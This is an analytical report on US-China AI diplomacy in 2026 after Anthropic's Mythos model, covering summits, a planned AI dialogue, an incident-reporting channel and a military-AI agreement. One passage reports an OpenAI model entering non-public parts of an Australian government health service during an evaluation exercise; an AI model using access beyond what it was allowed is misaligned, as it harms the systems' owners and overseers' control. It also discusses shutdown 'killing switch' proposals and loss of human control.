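The best evidence that Mythos mattered is the timing. The administration had neglected AI safety talks for more than a year, then put AI on the summit's agenda 17 days after Anthropic announced the model. The expected topics also suggest a link to Mythos. According to Geopolitechs, the Treasury official expected the two sides to discuss coordinating on AI safety and on threats from non-state actors, a term that covers criminal hackers and terrorists.

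The Journal expected Bessent to lead the American side. He was already Washington's lead negotiator with China on trade, so he might have got the job even if he had not spent much of April dealing with Mythos.

Geopolitechs argued at the time that governments tend to regulate a new technology after a shock. The Chernobyl disaster, for example, led to international rules on reporting nuclear accidents. Mythos might be such a shock, because it brought automated cyberattacks close enough to alarm even the American government. Singapore's cybersecurity agency had already written to every critical infrastructure operator in the country, asking their boards to reassess the threat from AI.

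The article also said Washington would need Beijing in particular because, if the United States restricted access to models like Mythos and China did not, terrorists and criminals could get equivalent ones from China. The American restrictions would then achieve little. This reasoning only works if Chinese developers are close behind, as Dario Amodei and others were saying that spring.

This is still one writer's interpretation, offered as a possibility. The summary of the Treasury official's statement does not mention Mythos. A second Journal report from about the same time listed three subjects for the planned talks: AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors using powerful open-source tools. Only the attacks resemble the danger from Mythos, and Mythos was not open-source. As leaders of the two strongest AI powers, Trump and Xi might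 well have discussed AI that spring even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

Beijing was more guarded than Washington before the summit. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry on 7 May who would lead the Chinese side, the ministry said it had "no information available at this time".

### Could the refusal have mattered in private?

The Times story came out more than two weeks after the Treasury official's statement, so it cannot have put AI on the agenda. The refusal itself might have done so, because American officials heard about it before the public did and the National Security Council was alarmed.

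The evidence that would help settle this is not public. The date of the Singapore meeting would help, because word of a mid-April meeting could have reached the Treasury before the 24th, whereas by the last days of the month the agenda was already public. It would also help to know when the council first heard of the exchange, and to see any briefing papers or draft agendas that mention it. On the Chinese side, the strongest evidence would be a request for access during the preparations for the summit.

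If the refusal did affect the talks in private, it isn't obvious how. A US official who heard about the request could have concluded that Beijing was worried about Mythos and that this was a good time to talk. A more suspicious official could have remembered Geneva and expected China to use safety talks to ask for American technology. The refusal might therefore have made Washington keener on talks, or more determined to keep them narrow. In Beijing, it might have persuaded someone that asking the company again was pointless and that the request had to go to the US government.

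The published story could also have influenced the summit, which began a few days later, because it gave both leaders a reason to bring up Chinese access to American models. Nothing either government published about the summit suggests that they did.

### What the Beijing summit produced

Trump's visit was the first by an American president since his own in 2017. Many people expected AI and chips to be among the main subjects, and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, joined the president's party at the last minute in Alaska. But the leaders spent little time on either subject. CSIS inferred from Trump's remarks to reporters on the flight home that the two sides had hardly discussed AI beyond working together on safety standards. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said they had not discussed chip export controls at all.

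Greer was speaking only about chips, but his remark is indirect evidence that access to Mythos did not come up either. China had been complaining about chip controls for years, and a Chinese delegation that wanted to argue about American restrictions would probably have started with those.

After the summit, China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published its analysis the following week. Two weeks earlier, an American newspaper had reported the planned talks, and Beijing had declined to confirm the report. By July, Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, treated it as settled that the two countries had agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety.

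When reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, he said that he had, that Xi had talked about American attacks on China, and that "what they do, we do too". CSIS called this a notable concession for a sitting president, because American intelligence agencies consistently describe China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States.

The comment weakens the argument that Mythos should be kept from China because Chinese state hacking is a special danger. If both countries attack each other's networks, Chinese companies have as much reason as American ones to want the best tool for finding flaws in their own systems. But a government can admit that it hacks its rival and still prefer the rival to have worse tools.

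The answer was also unscripted, and American policy did not visibly change because of it. The administration had already put trade first in December 2025, when it shelved plans to punish China for the Salt Typhoon break-ins at American telephone companies because officials feared that sanctions would damage a trade deal. Trump was therefore unlikely to let a think tank's request to an AI company disrupt a summit about trade.

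### Talks or a longer lead

American supporters of talks mostly argued that the danger was shared. At the unofficial meetings that Geopolitechs describes, American experts told their Chinese counterparts that an AI catastrophe in the United States would soon spread to China. They wanted the two countries to set up early warnings and share incident reports before anything went badly wrong. Some proposed building a "killing switch" into the most advanced systems so that people could always shut them down.

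Several former US officials made a more self-interested argument for talks in July. They thought talks would give Washington a valuable view of China's progress in AI and of the risks and weaknesses on the Chinese side, Chow reported. This should appeal to sceptics, because the Americans would learn something even if China conceded nothing. The drawback is that Chinese officials would also learn about the United States.

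Other Americans, such as Chris McGuire, thought the priority should be staying ahead. Anthropic wanted both talks and a wide American lead. In September, Amodei pressed the government to curb China's AI development. The Chinese foreign ministry publicly rejected his call on September 14, ten days before Xi was due at the White House, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

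The disagreement depends largely on how long the American lead can last. If the United States can stay a year or two ahead, it can wait, and China may offer more later. If a Chinese company will soon publish a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, only China can prevent it, so the United States has reason to talk now. The autumn estimates of how far Chinese models lag in hacking favour early talks.

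But senior officials did not discuss AI until September, more than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That was most of the lead that US government testers had estimated in May. China also had its own reasons not to hurry. Geopolitechs mentions a worry that a two-country arrangement would undercut Beijing's support for handling AI through the United Nations and its claim to speak for developing countries.

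### Xi's visit to Washington in September

In late August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set conditions for substantive talks and attacked Anthropic in the same post. The talks began less than a month later. It is unclear whether the United States had met any of the conditions.

The first conversation took place in New York shortly before Xi's visit, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. Both men are chiefly economic negotiators, and neither government has said publicly which technical experts, if any, joined them. Holding the dialogue within trade talks makes it easier for either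 side to link AI safety to chips and tariffs, much as the Chinese had done in Geneva.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the White House on the 24th, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Each government published its own version of the agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the American version, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version in English.

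| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The two versions match in substance and differ mainly over "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration prefers for AI in general. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use it. When asked about this on 26 September, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that China respected the American wording, and it still called the technology "artificial intelligence" in its published answer.

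CCTV's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) ("China and the United States reach eight points of consensus") gives China's list of eight outcomes, with AI seventh. The list does not mention Anthropic, Mythos or access to American models, and neither do the parts of the White House document that Berkowitz quotes.

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Neither government has explained who would answer on the channel, what counts as an incident or what the other side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

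A case from June shows how that might happen. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have seen an American system breaking into a government computer. A quick message from Washington could have kept them from treating it as espionage, if American officials had thought the incident serious enough to report and Chinese officials had believed them.

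The channel would do much less to address the worries behind the Singapore request. Bessent described it as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's own models. If an American company used Mythos to find a flaw in software that Chinese banks also ran, the model would have done what its user wanted, which is hard to call an incident. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are a similar case. It is not publicly known whether Washington told Beijing about them before the announcements, through this channel or any other.

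### The round due in November

Soon after the visit, Yuyuantantian published an article titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss"). It cites people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September, so the two countries had left the details for November.

Yuyuantantian expected the two sides to begin by defining a major risk and deciding what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of human control. They would then need rules on how quickly to report incidents, what to share and what would happen to a country that didn't comply. The account also wanted China to participate fully in discussions of AI, and wanted other countries to have a say. It did not mention access to American models.

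Bessent described the American plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them, and wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not promise an end to the rivalry. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

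The two agendas overlap on incident reports and might be compatible on testing. The exchange of testing methods is the item closest to what the Chinese think tank may have wanted in Singapore. But Chinese experts can learn how Americans measure a model's hacking ability without using the model, so the exchange would not have required Anthropic to reverse its refusal.

EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a date for the round by 17 November. At a press conference on 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue's first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily.

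Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. No report of a separate round of the AI dialogue had appeared by 5 December. The two governments may have treated the leaders' meeting as the November round, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue, or they may have postponed the round or held it quietly. A caption in a 24 November opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the next dialogue as due that month. The caption is weak evidence of a delay, because whoever wrote it may have been repeating the September announcement.

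The main AI result Washington claimed from the Shenzhen meeting was about weapons. The day after, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered this one of the trip's main achievements. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of guarding against AI's security risks and keeping it under human control.

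Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement might not restrain hacking much, because an attack using a model as capable as Mythos would still involve people if it were run like the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people directed Claude.

Trump used the same summit to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition made it unlikely that more countries would be brought in, as Yuyuantantian had hoped. Major disagreements also remained over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules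 on Chinese companies renting American chips abroad.

Nothing published about the Shenzhen meeting suggests that anyone raised Chinese access to Mythos or other American models. Officials could have done so privately, especially as some in Beijing had complained about Anthropic's ban in August. But if China had made access a serious demand, Yuyuantantian would have been a natural place to signal it, and the account left access out of its plans for November.

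Bessent's remarks suggest how Washington would have answered. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. He saw no conflict between that competition and the agreement on military AI.

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their tariff truce and planned cuts in import duties are still unsettled, so they will again have to divide their attention between AI and trade.
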